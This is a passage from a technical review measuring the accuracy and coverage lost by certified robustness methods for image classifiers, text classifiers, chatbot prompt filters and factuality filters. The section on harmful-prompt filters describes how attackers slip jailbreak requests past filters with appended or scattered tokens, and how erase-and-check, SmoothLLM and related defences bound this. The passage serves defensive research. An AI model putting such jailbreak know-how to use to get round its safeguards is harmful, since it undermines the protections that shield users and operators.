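Bubeck and Sellke's bound weakens as models grow, as long as their training data grows more slowly. More data also shrinks the part of the loss on images that comes from poor generalisation. Feldman's penalty falls when rare cases recur. It should fall further as models get better at inferring unfamiliar labels from related knowledge, because the penalty applies only to labels that the model could not otherwise predict. No model can infer an arbitrary fact about one person, such as a phone number, but the privacy guarantee is meant to keep such facts out of the model.

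The other limits hold however capable the model is. Interval arithmetic fails on the three points for ReLU networks of every size, and the ℓ∞ ceiling on smoothing falls as images gain pixels. Training cannot remove the limit on answer-only formats either. Developers can avoid all three limits without a better model, by switching to another proof method or by leaving room for reasoning before the answer. Neither change avoids Tsipras and colleagues' trade-off. Where a task has that structure, the attack removes evidence that the classifier needs, and only a narrower threat model would restore the lost accuracy.

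## Experiments on image classifiers

The accuracy a real image classifier loses through certification depends heavily on the proof method. Researchers mostly use randomized smoothing or interval bound propagation. Randomized smoothing reduces accuracy because the network has to classify noisy images. With interval bound propagation, the loss comes from training the network so that even loose bounds on its outputs are enough to verify it.

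### Randomized smoothing

Smoothing treats the network as a black box. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, run the network on a small batch of noisy copies and note the most common label.
2. Run the network on a fresh batch of 10,000 to 100,000 noisy copies and count how many get that label.
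3. From the count, compute a lower bound p on the probability that a noisy copy gets the label. The bound may be wrong with a probability of at most α, often 0.1%.
4. If p is above one half, return the label with a certified ℓ₂ radius of σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share p of a bell curve lies. Otherwise, abstain.

With noise of 0.5 and a bound of 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. This radius comes from the worst case, in which a flat boundary separates the winning label from the others. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the winning label's side, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations away, and an attacker has to move the picture that far before the vote is tied.

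Pixel values here run from 0 to 1. A radius of 0.64 lets an attacker change one colour value by 0.64, or all 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture by about 0.0016 each, which is less than half a step on the usual 0-to-255 scale.

For a given bound, the radius grows in proportion to the noise, but more noise also makes the vote less decisive. If doubling the noise from 0.5 to 1.0 cuts a picture's bound from 0.9 to 0.75, its radius only goes from 0.64 to 0.67. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2026) measured both effects on ImageNet with the same pretrained network at two noise levels. The table gives the percentage of pictures classified correctly with at least the stated radius. At radius 0, this percentage amounts to clean accuracy.

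| Certified radius | Noise of 0.5 | Noise of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.4 | 56.0 |
| 0.5 | 64.4 | 47.8 |
| 1.0 | 52.4 | 37.4 |
| 1.5 | 34.8 | 29.4 |
| 2.0 | 0.0 | 24.0 |

Doubling the noise from 0.5 to 1.0 lowers clean accuracy by 18 points, and the noisier classifier also certifies fewer pictures at every radius up to 1.5. It certifies more only at 2.0, where the classifier with noise of 0.5 certifies none because of the sampling. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies of a picture get the same label, the lower bound on that label's probability is only about 0.9993, or 3.2 standard deviations, so this classifier can't certify a radius above 1.6. Using 100,000 copies would raise this limit only to about 1.9.

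The extra compute is large too. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures, with up to 100,000 copies of each, takes over 1,500 GPU-hours, or nearly two minutes per picture. A smoothed classifier needs far fewer copies to return a label without a radius, about 100 in Sun and colleagues' experiments. Compute therefore increases roughly a hundredfold for a label alone, and ten thousandfold or more for a label with its own certificate.

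### From noisy training to denoisers

The certificate is valid for any network, but an ordinary network labels noisy pictures so erratically that few of its predictions can be certified. The first remedy was to train on noisy pictures, which lowers accuracy on clean ones. The second was to remove the noise before classifying. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues did this with an off-the-shelf diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise. Their method picks the point in the diffusion process whose noise level matches σ, removes all the noise in one step and passes the result to an ordinary pretrained classifier. The proof still holds because the denoiser and classifier together count as one network.

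Part of the remaining loss comes from the denoiser's errors. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) show in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* that the denoised picture equals the original plus σ times the error in the model's estimate of the noise. At high noise levels, the classifier therefore receives pictures unlike those it was trained on.

Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, combined the two jobs in a single network, rRCM. They first trained it to represent the same picture similarly at neighbouring noise levels, then fine-tuned it to predict labels. The table gives their ImageNet results and the time to certify one picture on one GPU. The 2022 method used 10,000 noisy copies, and the others 100,000.

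| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy pictures (2019) | 67.0 | 49.0 | 37.0 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 15.0 | 1 min 20 s |
| Diffusion denoiser (2022), re-run | 76.2 | 61.0 | 41.4 | 28.0 | 21.2 | 17.2 | 3 min 52 s |
| rRCM-B | 76.8 | 63.0 | 45.6 | 34.8 | 28.0 | 22.6 | 53 s |
| rRCM-B-Deep | 77.4 | 64.0 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 32.6 | 25.0 | 1 min 41 s |

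These are no longer the highest figures at every radius. Sun and colleagues' low-noise classifier does slightly better at 0.5 and 1.0, and Hedayatnia and colleagues later reported a new best on ImageNet by training the classifier on the denoiser's worst errors. But Lei and colleagues provide a matched baseline, which is rarer. The classifier used in their re-run of the 2022 method is 81.35% accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures and 76.2% accurate with noise and a denoiser in front of it, a loss of about 5 points. rRCM-B, which has the same number of parameters, loses about 4.6 points.

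Both losses are rough estimates, because the smoothed scores come from only 500 pictures and have a margin of error of nearly 4 points either way. They are also understated, because the rRCM rows combine several classifiers. Lei and colleagues certified each picture at noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and with 100,000 copies only the highest level can reach a radius of 2.0. The classifier that certifies 28.0% of pictures at that radius is probably much less than 76.8% accurate on clean pictures.

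A user who accepts only certified answers loses far more than 5 points of accuracy. At radius 0.5, the 2022 method gives such a user a correct answer on 61.0% of pictures, compared with 81.35% for the unrestricted classifier.

### Interval bound propagation

Smoothing produces probabilistic ℓ₂ certificates, which are weak for ℓ∞ changes on large images. Recent work on deterministic ℓ∞ certificates mostly uses networks trained with interval bound propagation. This method starts with the range of values an attacker could give each pixel and applies interval arithmetic layer by layer.

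In a toy example, a picture has two pixels, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and an attacker can change each by 0.1. The first neuron computes x₁ + x₂ and the second x₁ − x₂. The margin of the right label over the wrong one is the first neuron's output minus the second's, minus 0.5. For the unaltered picture, the outputs are 1.0 and 0.2, so the margin is 0.3.

Under attack, the first neuron lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and the second between 0 and 0.4. A ReLU would leave both ranges unchanged, since neither goes below zero. The smallest margin that interval arithmetic can guarantee is 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the verifier can't certify the picture. But the first neuron reaches its minimum only if x₁ falls, and the second reaches its maximum only if x₁ rises, so these extremes can't occur together. The difference between the neurons is always 2x₂, so the true minimum margin is 2 × 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.1, and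 no attack works. If the attacker could change each pixel by only 0.05, interval arithmetic would give 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.1 and certify the picture.

In a deep network this looseness compounds, so developers have to train the network to keep the ranges narrow. Pure interval training does this by minimising the loss at the worst margins the ranges allow. It makes networks easy to verify but greatly reduces their accuracy. Training with tighter bounds usually produces worse networks than interval training does, apparently because tighter bounds make the training objective less smooth.

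Recent methods mix interval bounds with attacks. MTL-IBP minimises α times the interval loss plus 1 − α times the loss on an attacked picture. (The weight α is unrelated to the error probability in smoothing.) SABR finds a damaging change with an attack, then computes ranges only for a small box around it. Neither training loss is a valid bound on the worst case, but this doesn't weaken the guarantee, because a separate verifier checks the finished network.

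### AD-CERT

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) changes the attack half of this mixture and keeps the interval half the same. Its method, AD-CERT, starts with an adversarially trained "teacher" network and trains a second network of the same design to give the same probabilities on an attacked picture as the teacher gives on the clean one. Ordinary adversarial training always rewards a larger margin for the right label, whereas the teacher's probabilities set a finite target.

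The table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy. TinyImageNet contains small pictures in 200 classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds alone | 67.5 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 26.8 / 19.8 |
| SABR | 77.9 / 63.6 | 52.7 / 35.3 | 30.6 / 21.0 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 / 64.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 36.0 / 27.7 |
| CC-DIST | 81.6 / 64.6 | 55.1 / 35.5 | 43.8 / 27.9 |
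| AD-CERT | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 |
| Adversarially trained teacher | 88.7 / about 0 | 73.6 / about 0 | 46.8 / about 0 |

AD-CERT certifies more images than the other certified methods in the table, but by at most half a percentage point. CC-DIST, which also learns from a teacher, has higher clean accuracy on all three tasks. SortNet, whose architecture limits how fast the output can change, certifies 40.4% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, well ahead of both. It does poorly on the other two tasks.

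The teachers score zero because the verifier could not certify any of the first ten pictures within 1,000 seconds each. These scores don't show that the teachers are fragile, since at 2/255 the teacher withstands AutoAttack on 72.4% of pictures, compared with 68.4% for its certified student.

The teacher is not an unrestricted baseline, because adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel found that none of the 186 hardened models matched the clean accuracy of the best ordinary model. Another of Melis and colleagues' experiments gives a better baseline: a network of the same design, which learned from a teacher on clean pictures only, reached 89.9% on CIFAR-10. Since the design can reach at least that accuracy, AD-CERT loses at least 10.7 points of clean accuracy at 2/255 and 36.2 points at 8/255.

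These figures also allow a rough estimate of how much of the loss comes from the property and how much from the proof method. At 2/255, adversarial training lowers accuracy by about 1 point, from 89.9% to 88.7%, and making the network certifiable lowers it by another 9.5. At 8/255, adversarial training lowers it by 11 to 16 points, depending on which of Melis and colleagues' two accuracies for the teacher is used, and making the network certifiable lowers it by another 20 to 25. The split is approximate because adversarial training may not find the best robust network, but in both cases most of the loss comes from requiring a proof. Better verification of the same network would recover little of this loss. The share of pictures on which AD-CERT's network withstands AutoAttack is only 3.3 points higher than the certified share at 2/255, and less than 1 point higher at 8/255.

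### Comparing whole trade-off curves

Small leads in such tables depend on tuning. When Melis and colleagues ran CC-DIST with AD-CERT's settings and teacher, it certified 59.8% of images at 2/255, nearly 5 points below its published figure. Every method also has settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. In MTL-IBP, lowering the interval weight raises clean accuracy and may at first raise certified accuracy too, but certified accuracy collapses if the weight falls too far.

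A method's reported clean and certified accuracy are one point on a trade-off curve, and the choice of point partly reflects the developers' preferences. Two published results for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10, at a perturbation size of 2/255, are 80.1% clean with 63.2% certified, and 78.8% clean with 64.4% certified. Neither result is better overall, because each is higher on one measure. A new method can appear to beat an old one only because its developers chose a different compromise or searched longer for good settings.

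*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, an ICML paper by Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), compared entire curves instead. For each method and task, an automatic search tried 300 combinations of settings and kept the Pareto front, which is the set of combinations that no other combination matched on both measures and beat on at least one. All the methods used the same network design and search budget.

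The new settings improved most published results, often by a lot. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they raised the clean accuracy of CROWN-IBP, a 2020 method that combines interval bounds with tighter ones, from 67.6% to 76.3%. Its certified accuracy rose from 57.1% to 60.9%, which halved its gap with MTL-IBP on that measure. When Kaulen and colleagues re-ran the old settings in their own software, they got similar results to the original papers, so the gains come from tuning.

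The biggest change in ranking is on TinyImageNet. In the earlier comparison, SABR had lower certified accuracy than MTL-IBP (21.0% against 27.7%) and lower clean accuracy. After tuning, SABR has higher clean accuracy (for example, 42.1% with 27.4% certified), while MTL-IBP has higher certified accuracy (30.7% with 39.8% clean), so the choice depends on which of the two the user needs more.

On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, the apparent progress of several years nearly disappears when plain interval training, a method from 2018, is given good settings. It then reaches 51.0% clean accuracy and 35.4% certified accuracy. All four main methods contribute points to the joint front of these two measures. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled.

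AD-CERT's lead also shrinks. On TinyImageNet, a re-tuned SABR beats it on both clean accuracy (40.6% against 40.1%) and certified accuracy (28.9% against 28.2%). On CIFAR-10, AD-CERT still has the highest certified accuracy of the methods that use ordinary ReLU networks. Melis and colleagues report one main setting per task, so nobody can yet compare AD-CERT's full trade-off between clean and certified accuracy with those of other methods.

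Kaulen and colleagues' figures are somewhat too high because they followed common practice in the field and chose settings by their results on the test pictures. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search with separate validation pictures, the curves were almost always worse, which suggests that earlier papers also overstated their results. Verification was also slow, taking 1,311 hours for the final MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Cutting the time limit per picture from 1,000 to 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours and left the front unchanged.

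### Certificates against small patches

The loss looks different against a patch attacker, who can replace every pixel inside one small region, anywhere in the image, but can't change the rest. This attack represents a sticker on an object in front of a camera. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two main defences, voting and masking.

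A voting defence classifies many partial views of the picture, such as narrow strips, and returns the most common label. In one example, four of five strips vote "panda" and one votes "cat". A patch that overlaps two panda strips could change both votes to "cat", giving "cat" a 3–2 majority, so the original 4–1 result can't be certified. Voting also lowers accuracy, because each vote is based on a small part of the picture. Even among the ImageNet pictures that the voting defence PatchGuard classified correctly, it could certify only 47.6% in its original experiment.

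Masking defences such as PatchCleanser hide one area of the image at a time and show the classifier everything else. If a mask covers the whole patch, nothing the attacker controls reaches the classifier. An image is certified only if the classifier gives the true label on every masked copy, so one mask that hides a crucial detail is enough to prevent certification.

Clean accuracy should fall much less than with ℓ∞ certificates. The attacker can alter only a small part of the picture, rather than every pixel as in the ℓ∞ case, so the defence needs to remove only a small area. On an unaltered picture, a mask usually leaves enough of the object visible. The backbone, the network that classifies the picture, also keeps its ordinary weights, because developers don't have to train it for narrow intervals or heavy noise.

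The guarantee is narrow. It doesn't cover faint changes spread across the picture, and it depends on the assumed patch size. When Zhou and colleagues enlarged the patch to 96 pixels across, PatchGuard could no longer certify any ImageNet picture. Their own voting method, CostCert, still certified up to 57.3% of pictures, but only for the weaker property that the true label stays in a short list of top answers.

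### Mixing and routing

If a certified classifier is less accurate on ordinary pictures, a developer might combine it with an ordinary classifier. Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, average the two classifiers' probabilities, with a weight of α on the certified one and 1 − α on the ordinary one. They prove that a certificate still holds if α is at least one half and the certified classifier's margin is at least (1 − α)/α throughout the radius.

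The proof assumes the worst case, in which an attack makes the ordinary classifier put all its probability on a wrong label. This moves the mixed margin by 1 − α in the wrong direction. The certified classifier moves it by α times its own margin in the right direction, so the label stays the same if α times that margin is at least 1 − α. The certified classifier therefore needs a margin of at least 0.25 when α = 0.8, and a margin of 1, which means complete certainty, when α = 0.5.

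The certified radius shrinks accordingly. Suppose a classifier's probabilities change at a limited rate and an image has a margin of 0.6. When α is 0.8, only the part of the margin above 0.25 counts towards the radius, so the image keeps 58% of its original radius.

Bai and colleagues found that mixing noticeably improved the trade-off on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy close to the ordinary classifier's and resistance to attacks close to the robust one's. But mixing leaves fewer pictures certified, and the theorem implies that the mixed classifier gives the same label as the certified one on all pictures that keep their certificates. The ordinary classifier can therefore correct mistakes only on pictures that have no certificate in the mixture.

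Routing sends each picture to one classifier instead of averaging. The router needs its own certificate, since an attacker could otherwise push a picture towards the weaker classifier. Sun and colleagues use a smoothed router that chooses a noise level for each picture and can assign a different classifier to each level. The final radius is the smaller of the router's and the classifier's, and the two error probabilities add up. If one of the classifiers is an ordinary network, pictures sent to it have no certificate.

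Their results are less favourable than their description of a better trade-off suggests. On ImageNet, the routed system scores 74.0% at radius 0 after fine-tuning, then 60.6%, 48.0% and 33.6% at 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. A single classifier with noise of 0.5 beats it at all four. Routing does better at radius 2.0, where it certifies 17.0% of pictures and the single classifier certifies none. On CIFAR-10, the classifier with noise of 0.5 is also ahead up to a radius of 1.25, and certifying a picture took 22.6 seconds with routing and 14.1 without it. Routing provides one system that covers both small and large radii, with a modest loss at the small ones.

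### Measured losses

The table compares each classifier's clean accuracy with that of an unrestricted classifier of the same design or size. For CIFAR-10, the unrestricted figure is 89.9%, the clean accuracy of Melis and colleagues' network. For TinyImageNet, it is the clean accuracy of their adversarially trained teacher, which an ordinary network would probably beat. The smoothing rows give the best clean accuracy over several noise levels. All the losses are therefore probably underestimates, apart from sampling error.

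| Property and method | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy | Matched unrestricted accuracy | Loss in clean accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ℓ₂ 0.5, diffusion denoiser | 61.0% | 76.2% | 81.4% | 5.2 |
| ImageNet, ℓ₂ 0.5, rRCM-B | 63.0% | 76.8% | 81.4% | 4.6 |
| TinyImageNet, ℓ∞ 1/255, AD-CERT | 28.2% | 40.1% | at least 46.8% | at least 6.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255, AD-CERT | 65.1% | 79.2% | at least 89.9% | at least 10.7 |
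| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255, AD-CERT | 35.8% | 53.7% | at least 89.9% | at least 36.2 |

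## Experiments on text classifiers, filters and factual claims

Certified image classifiers mostly lose accuracy. Language systems with a guarantee more often lose coverage, as when a filter refuses a harmless request or software deletes true statements along with false ones. Text classifiers are an exception because they choose from a fixed list of labels, which lets researchers certify them in much the same way as image classifiers and measure the loss in accuracy.

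### Certifying a text classifier by deleting words

*RS-Del* (2023) smooths a classifier by deleting random parts of its input sequence, because small amounts of noise can be added to an image's pixels but not to a word. *CERT-ED* (2024) extends this method to text with more than two possible labels. The classifier labels thousands of copies of a text, each with different words deleted at random, and returns the most common label. The certified radius is measured in single-word insertions, deletions and replacements.

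The certificate depends on the chance that deletion removes every word the attacker changed. Suppose each word is deleted with probability 0.9 and the attacker replaces r words. With probability 0.9^r, all the replacements are deleted from a copy, and the words that remain could equally have come from the original text. The attack can therefore lower the winning label's share of the vote by at most 1 − 0.9^r. If there are two labels and the winner has 95% of the vote, five replacements leave it with at least 54%, so the label can't change. With six replacements the guaranteed share is 48%, so the certified radius is five words.

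A higher deletion rate gives larger certificates but leaves the classifier with fewer words. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) makes the rate depend on the length of the text. Its main setting deletes 90% of the words in texts of up to average length and a larger share of longer ones. Yelp reviews average 134 words, so about 13 words remain from a review of average length or longer. A second version, AdaptDel+, tunes the rate separately for each range of lengths.

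The unrestricted baseline is RoBERTa, the same pretrained language model, without any deletion. The table gives clean accuracy in percent and the mean certified radius in words, with misclassified texts counted as zero. (One of the paper's tables attaches the wrong names to two data sets. The names here follow its other tables.)

| Task | Unrestricted | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ | Mean radius, AdaptDel | Mean radius, AdaptDel+ |
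|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, five grades | 69.3 | 57.0 | 56.2 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| IMDB film reviews, two labels | 93.5 | 88.0 | 88.1 | 2.86 | 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin, spam or not | 98.0 | 97.7 | 96.9 | 6.25 | 12.35 |
| LUN, unreliable news | 99.2 | 97.9 | 95.1 | 5.65 | 10.69 |

AdaptDel loses 12.3 points of accuracy on Yelp but only 0.3 on spam, where its certificates cover six times as many edits. This is probably because a spam message contains many clues, so a few surviving words are usually enough to identify it, whereas the difference between a three-star and a four-star review may depend on one phrase. Raising the minimum deletion rate from 50% to 95% cuts accuracy on Yelp from 67.9% to 48.4% and raises the mean radius only from 0.16 to 1.41 words. The same change on SpamAssassin lowers accuracy by half a point and raises the mean radius from 0.53 to 11.58 words.

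Part of the loss on Yelp probably comes from the property being proved rather than the proof method. Inserting "not" can reverse the meaning of a review, so a classifier certified against one insertion has to ignore a word that ought to matter. This is the trade-off in Tsipras and colleagues' theorem, where the attack removes real evidence. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that counting edits only approximates whether the meaning is preserved. Counting edits also leaves out attackers who rephrase a whole text.

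Certifying a text takes 5,000 passes through the network, or about two to four seconds with AdaptDel. Huang and colleagues also allow a 5% chance that a certificate is wrong, while work on images often allows 0.1%.

### Filters for harmful prompts

Many chatbots have a filter that reads each prompt first and blocks harmful ones. Attackers can sometimes get a harmful request past the filter by adding text that looks meaningless to a person. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave an early guarantee against such additions, using a procedure called erase-and-check.

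In the simplest case, the attacker adds text at the end. Erase-and-check runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token (a word or piece of a word), then without its last two, and so on up to a set number. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions. If an attacker adds no more than that number of tokens to a harmful request, one of the versions is the original request, so the prompt can't get through if the filter flags that request on its own.

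This makes the certified detection rate easy to measure, because it is at least as high as the filter's detection rate on ordinary harmful prompts. The rate was 92% on 520 harmful prompts with the language model Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 harmful prompts with DistilBERT, a much smaller model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task.

The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add text. For a prompt of 100 tokens, a guarantee against up to 20 tokens added at the end takes 21 checks. If the 20 tokens may form a block anywhere in the prompt, it takes about 1,800. If the attacker may scatter six tokens through the prompt, the filter has to check every way of erasing up to six tokens, or about 1.3 billion versions of the prompt. Kumar and colleagues' test prompts were evidently much shorter, but the filter for six scattered tokens still took 28 seconds per prompt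 on average, compared with 0.3 seconds for the 20-token block.

Each additional check can also raise a false alarm. Without erasing, the DistilBERT filter let through all 120 harmless test prompts. With protection against a 20-token block, it let through 98.3%, blocking two. The Llama 2 version blocked about 3% when it protected against 20 tokens added at the end of the prompt, and its accuracy fell faster when the block could be anywhere.

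A loss of two or three points is small, but ChatGPT wrote the harmless prompts, and real users probably ask more questions that resemble harmful ones. The bigger weakness is the threat model, because the guarantee doesn't cover attackers who reword a request instead of adding to it.

Later methods cover more kinds of attack, but with weaker guarantees. SmoothLLM, also from 2023, randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses. Its original certificate assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that the success of known attacks declines gradually, and replaced the assumption with a failure probability estimated from those attacks. The new certificate is more realistic, but the estimate may not hold for new kinds of attack. The thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially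 Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes SmoothLLM's loss on ordinary language tasks as "modest, yet non-negligible". *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) continues this approach and bounds the probability that the defence succeeds.

Another approach uses a language model to judge each prompt and certifies the judge's error rate statistically. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) searches for instructions to the judge that, with a stated confidence, keep the share of missed attacks below a chosen limit. The bound holds only for attacks drawn from the same mix as the labelled examples, so it doesn't cover an attacker who adapts to the filter. The search may also find no instructions that qualify. The method doesn't limit the share of harmless prompts blocked, so it doesn't bound the loss of usefulness. *C-SafeGen* (2026)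 bounds the risk of the text the model generates instead of the prompt.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that if a filter is much faster than the model it protects, some models accept harmful prompts that the filter can hardly distinguish from harmless ones. Such a filter therefore cannot stop every attack on every model without also blocking harmless prompts, which is a theoretical reason to look beyond prompts.

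### Keeping a chatbot to its subject

A health service may want its chatbot to discuss only health, even with a user who tries to trick it. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) proposed a guarantee of this kind. Its method, VALID, adds a small "guide" model trained only on text about the permitted subject.

The main model proposes an answer, and VALID compares the probability that the main model gives this answer to this prompt with the probability that the guide produces the same text without seeing any prompt. If the main model's probability is too many times larger, the answer is probably off topic, and VALID rejects it. The main model can then generate another answer, up to a set number of times, after which VALID abstains.

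The operator sets 2^k, the largest permitted ratio per token between the main model's probability and the guide's. VALID returns an answer of N tokens only if the main model's probability for it is at most 2^(kN) times the guide's. The chance of returning that answer on one try therefore can't exceed 2^(kN) times the guide's probability, and allowing T tries multiplies this limit by at most T. Since the guide isn't given the prompt, no wording of the prompt can raise the limit.

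Suppose the permitted ratio is 4 per token and the guide gives each token of a ten-token answer about tax fraud a probability of 0.01. With one try, no prompt can make the system give that exact answer with a probability above (4 × 0.01)^10, or about 1 in 100 trillion. For a ten-token health answer whose tokens each get a probability of 0.05 from the guide, the limit is about 1 in 10 million. If the main model gives each of those tokens a probability of 0.1, its probability of producing the exact answer is 1 in 10 billion, which is already below the limit.

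The certificate limits the probability of each off-topic answer separately. A question about tax fraud has an enormous number of possible answers, and their small probabilities could add up to a large one. No one can list every off-topic answer, so Emde and colleagues checked the limit on a finite sample.

Tests of VALID on medical questions measured the loss of usefulness, with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as the main model and a guide of 184 million parameters. At a limit of 10⁻⁵ per answer, VALID rejected 15% of legitimate answers with only one try. The tests also used PubMedQA, a benchmark of questions about medical research. A question counted only if the main model chose the right option and VALID accepted the correct written answer.

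| Limit on each sampled off-topic answer | PubMedQA score | Share of the correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4% | – |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% | 9% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% | 35% |

The main model is the same in every row, so the whole loss comes from the restriction. Allowing more tries recovers some of the rejected answers, but uses more compute and slightly loosens the limit.

The certificate also has a gap because the guide does not see the prompt. In Emde and colleagues' example, a tax chatbot may properly answer "Once a year" when asked how often a tax report is due, but it might then give the same answer when asked how often to shower. The guide may also fail to distinguish a sentence from its opposite, so the certificate covers the subject of an answer but not its truth.

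### Deleting doubtful claims

Conformal factuality deals with truth, or at least with agreement with a reference. It deletes claims from an answer until a stated share of answers should contain no false ones. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced the method, which works as follows:

1. Collect the model's answers to a set of calibration questions, split each answer into separate claims and mark every claim true or false.
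2. Score each claim for reliability. One way is to generate five more answers to the same question and count how many contain the claim.
3. For each calibration answer, find the lowest cut-off that would remove all its false claims.
4. Sort these cut-offs from lowest to highest. With n calibration answers and an error target of α, take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. In each new answer, delete every claim that scores below this cut-off and join the rest into a readable text.

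With 99 calibration answers and an error target of 10%, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th cut-off. A new answer also has an unknown cut-off that would remove all its false claims. If the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, this cut-off is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places before, between or after the 99 known ones. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than the threshold, in which case the threshold removes every false claim.

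Here α is the share of answers that are allowed to still contain a false claim, whereas in smoothing it is the chance of a wrong certificate. This share is averaged over all questions, so the method can meet its target overall and miss it badly on one topic. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) extends the guarantee to chosen groups of prompts. An answer with no claims left counts as correct, so the method can always meet its target by deleting every claim.

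Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, with 50 questions from each of three data sets. For short biographies, only about a quarter of the original answers were free of false claims. Deleting around half the claims raised this share to about 80%. On Natural Questions, which contains real queries to Google, deleting about a quarter of the claims raised the share by roughly 15 points from 78%. On competition mathematics, deleting only about 10% of the claims produced a similar gain.

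Losses were heavier in more recent tests. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) applied the method to agents that search Wikipedia up to three times before they answer. The tests used GPT-6 Luna and the older, smaller Llama 3.1 8B, with 60 questions from each of three data sets. An answer is fully supported if the checker judged every claim in it supported. The table gives percentages.

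| Model and data set | Fully supported, no filter | Answered at 90% target | Claims deleted at 90% | Answered at 95% target | Claims deleted at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, HotpotQA | 81.4 | 79.6 | 37.7 | 36.5 | 76.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Natural Questions | 65.3 | 51.4 | 64.0 | 17.2 | 89.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna, TriviaQA | 85.3 | 74.4 | 30.3 | 51.2 | 56.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 70.9 | 77.6 | 39.7 | 38.7 | 72.9 |
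| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 64.8 | 51.2 | 65.6 | 21.0 | 88.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 66.8 | 73.5 | 43.8 | 60.2 | 60.9 |

Without the filter, GPT-6 Luna gave a fully supported answer to about 65% of the Natural Questions. With a 95% target, that fell to about 15%. Nearly all the remaining answers were empty, which count as successes under the method. Much less usefulness is lost when the model already meets the target. On TriviaQA, where 85% of GPT-6 Luna's answers were fully supported before filtering, an 80% target left 98% of questions with an answer and deleted under 2% of claims.

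The small calibration sets explain part of the loss at 95%. Each threshold came from the cut-offs of 30 answers, and the rank to use, 31 × 0.95, rounds up to 30, so the threshold was the highest cut-off. A single calibration answer with one false but high-scoring claim was enough to leave most of the other answers empty. A larger calibration set would make the threshold less extreme.

The scoring method probably matters too. At a 92.5% target on Natural Questions, GPT-6 Luna lost 76% of its claims, whereas GPT-4 had lost about a quarter at a similar level in 2024. This doesn't show that the newer model is less truthful, because the claims were scored differently. Mohri and Hashimoto scored claims by how often GPT-4 repeated them, while Rehman and Yeh used a small separate model's measure of how similar each claim was to the retrieved passages. A better language model helps little if the score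 doesn't separate its true claims from its false ones. Each model in Rehman and Yeh's tests also judged its own claims, so the rows for the two models are not strictly comparable.

### When questions differ from the calibration set

The proof assumes that new answers resemble the calibration answers. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when they don't. They set thresholds with Mohri and Hashimoto's labelled GPT-4 claims and applied them to answers from Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The share of answers free of false claims could then fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was large in mathematics. Some scoring methods avoided a drop with this model, but they kept far fewer true claims and did not avoid one consistently with other models.

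In another test, Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims with plausible false ones. Correctness fell sharply as the share rose. Including enough of these false claims in the calibration set too restored correctness to the target level, but many more answers were empty. An operator who expects false claims like these can therefore keep the guarantee by accepting more empty answers, but has to guess how many false claims to expect. When the guess was too low, correctness was far below the target.

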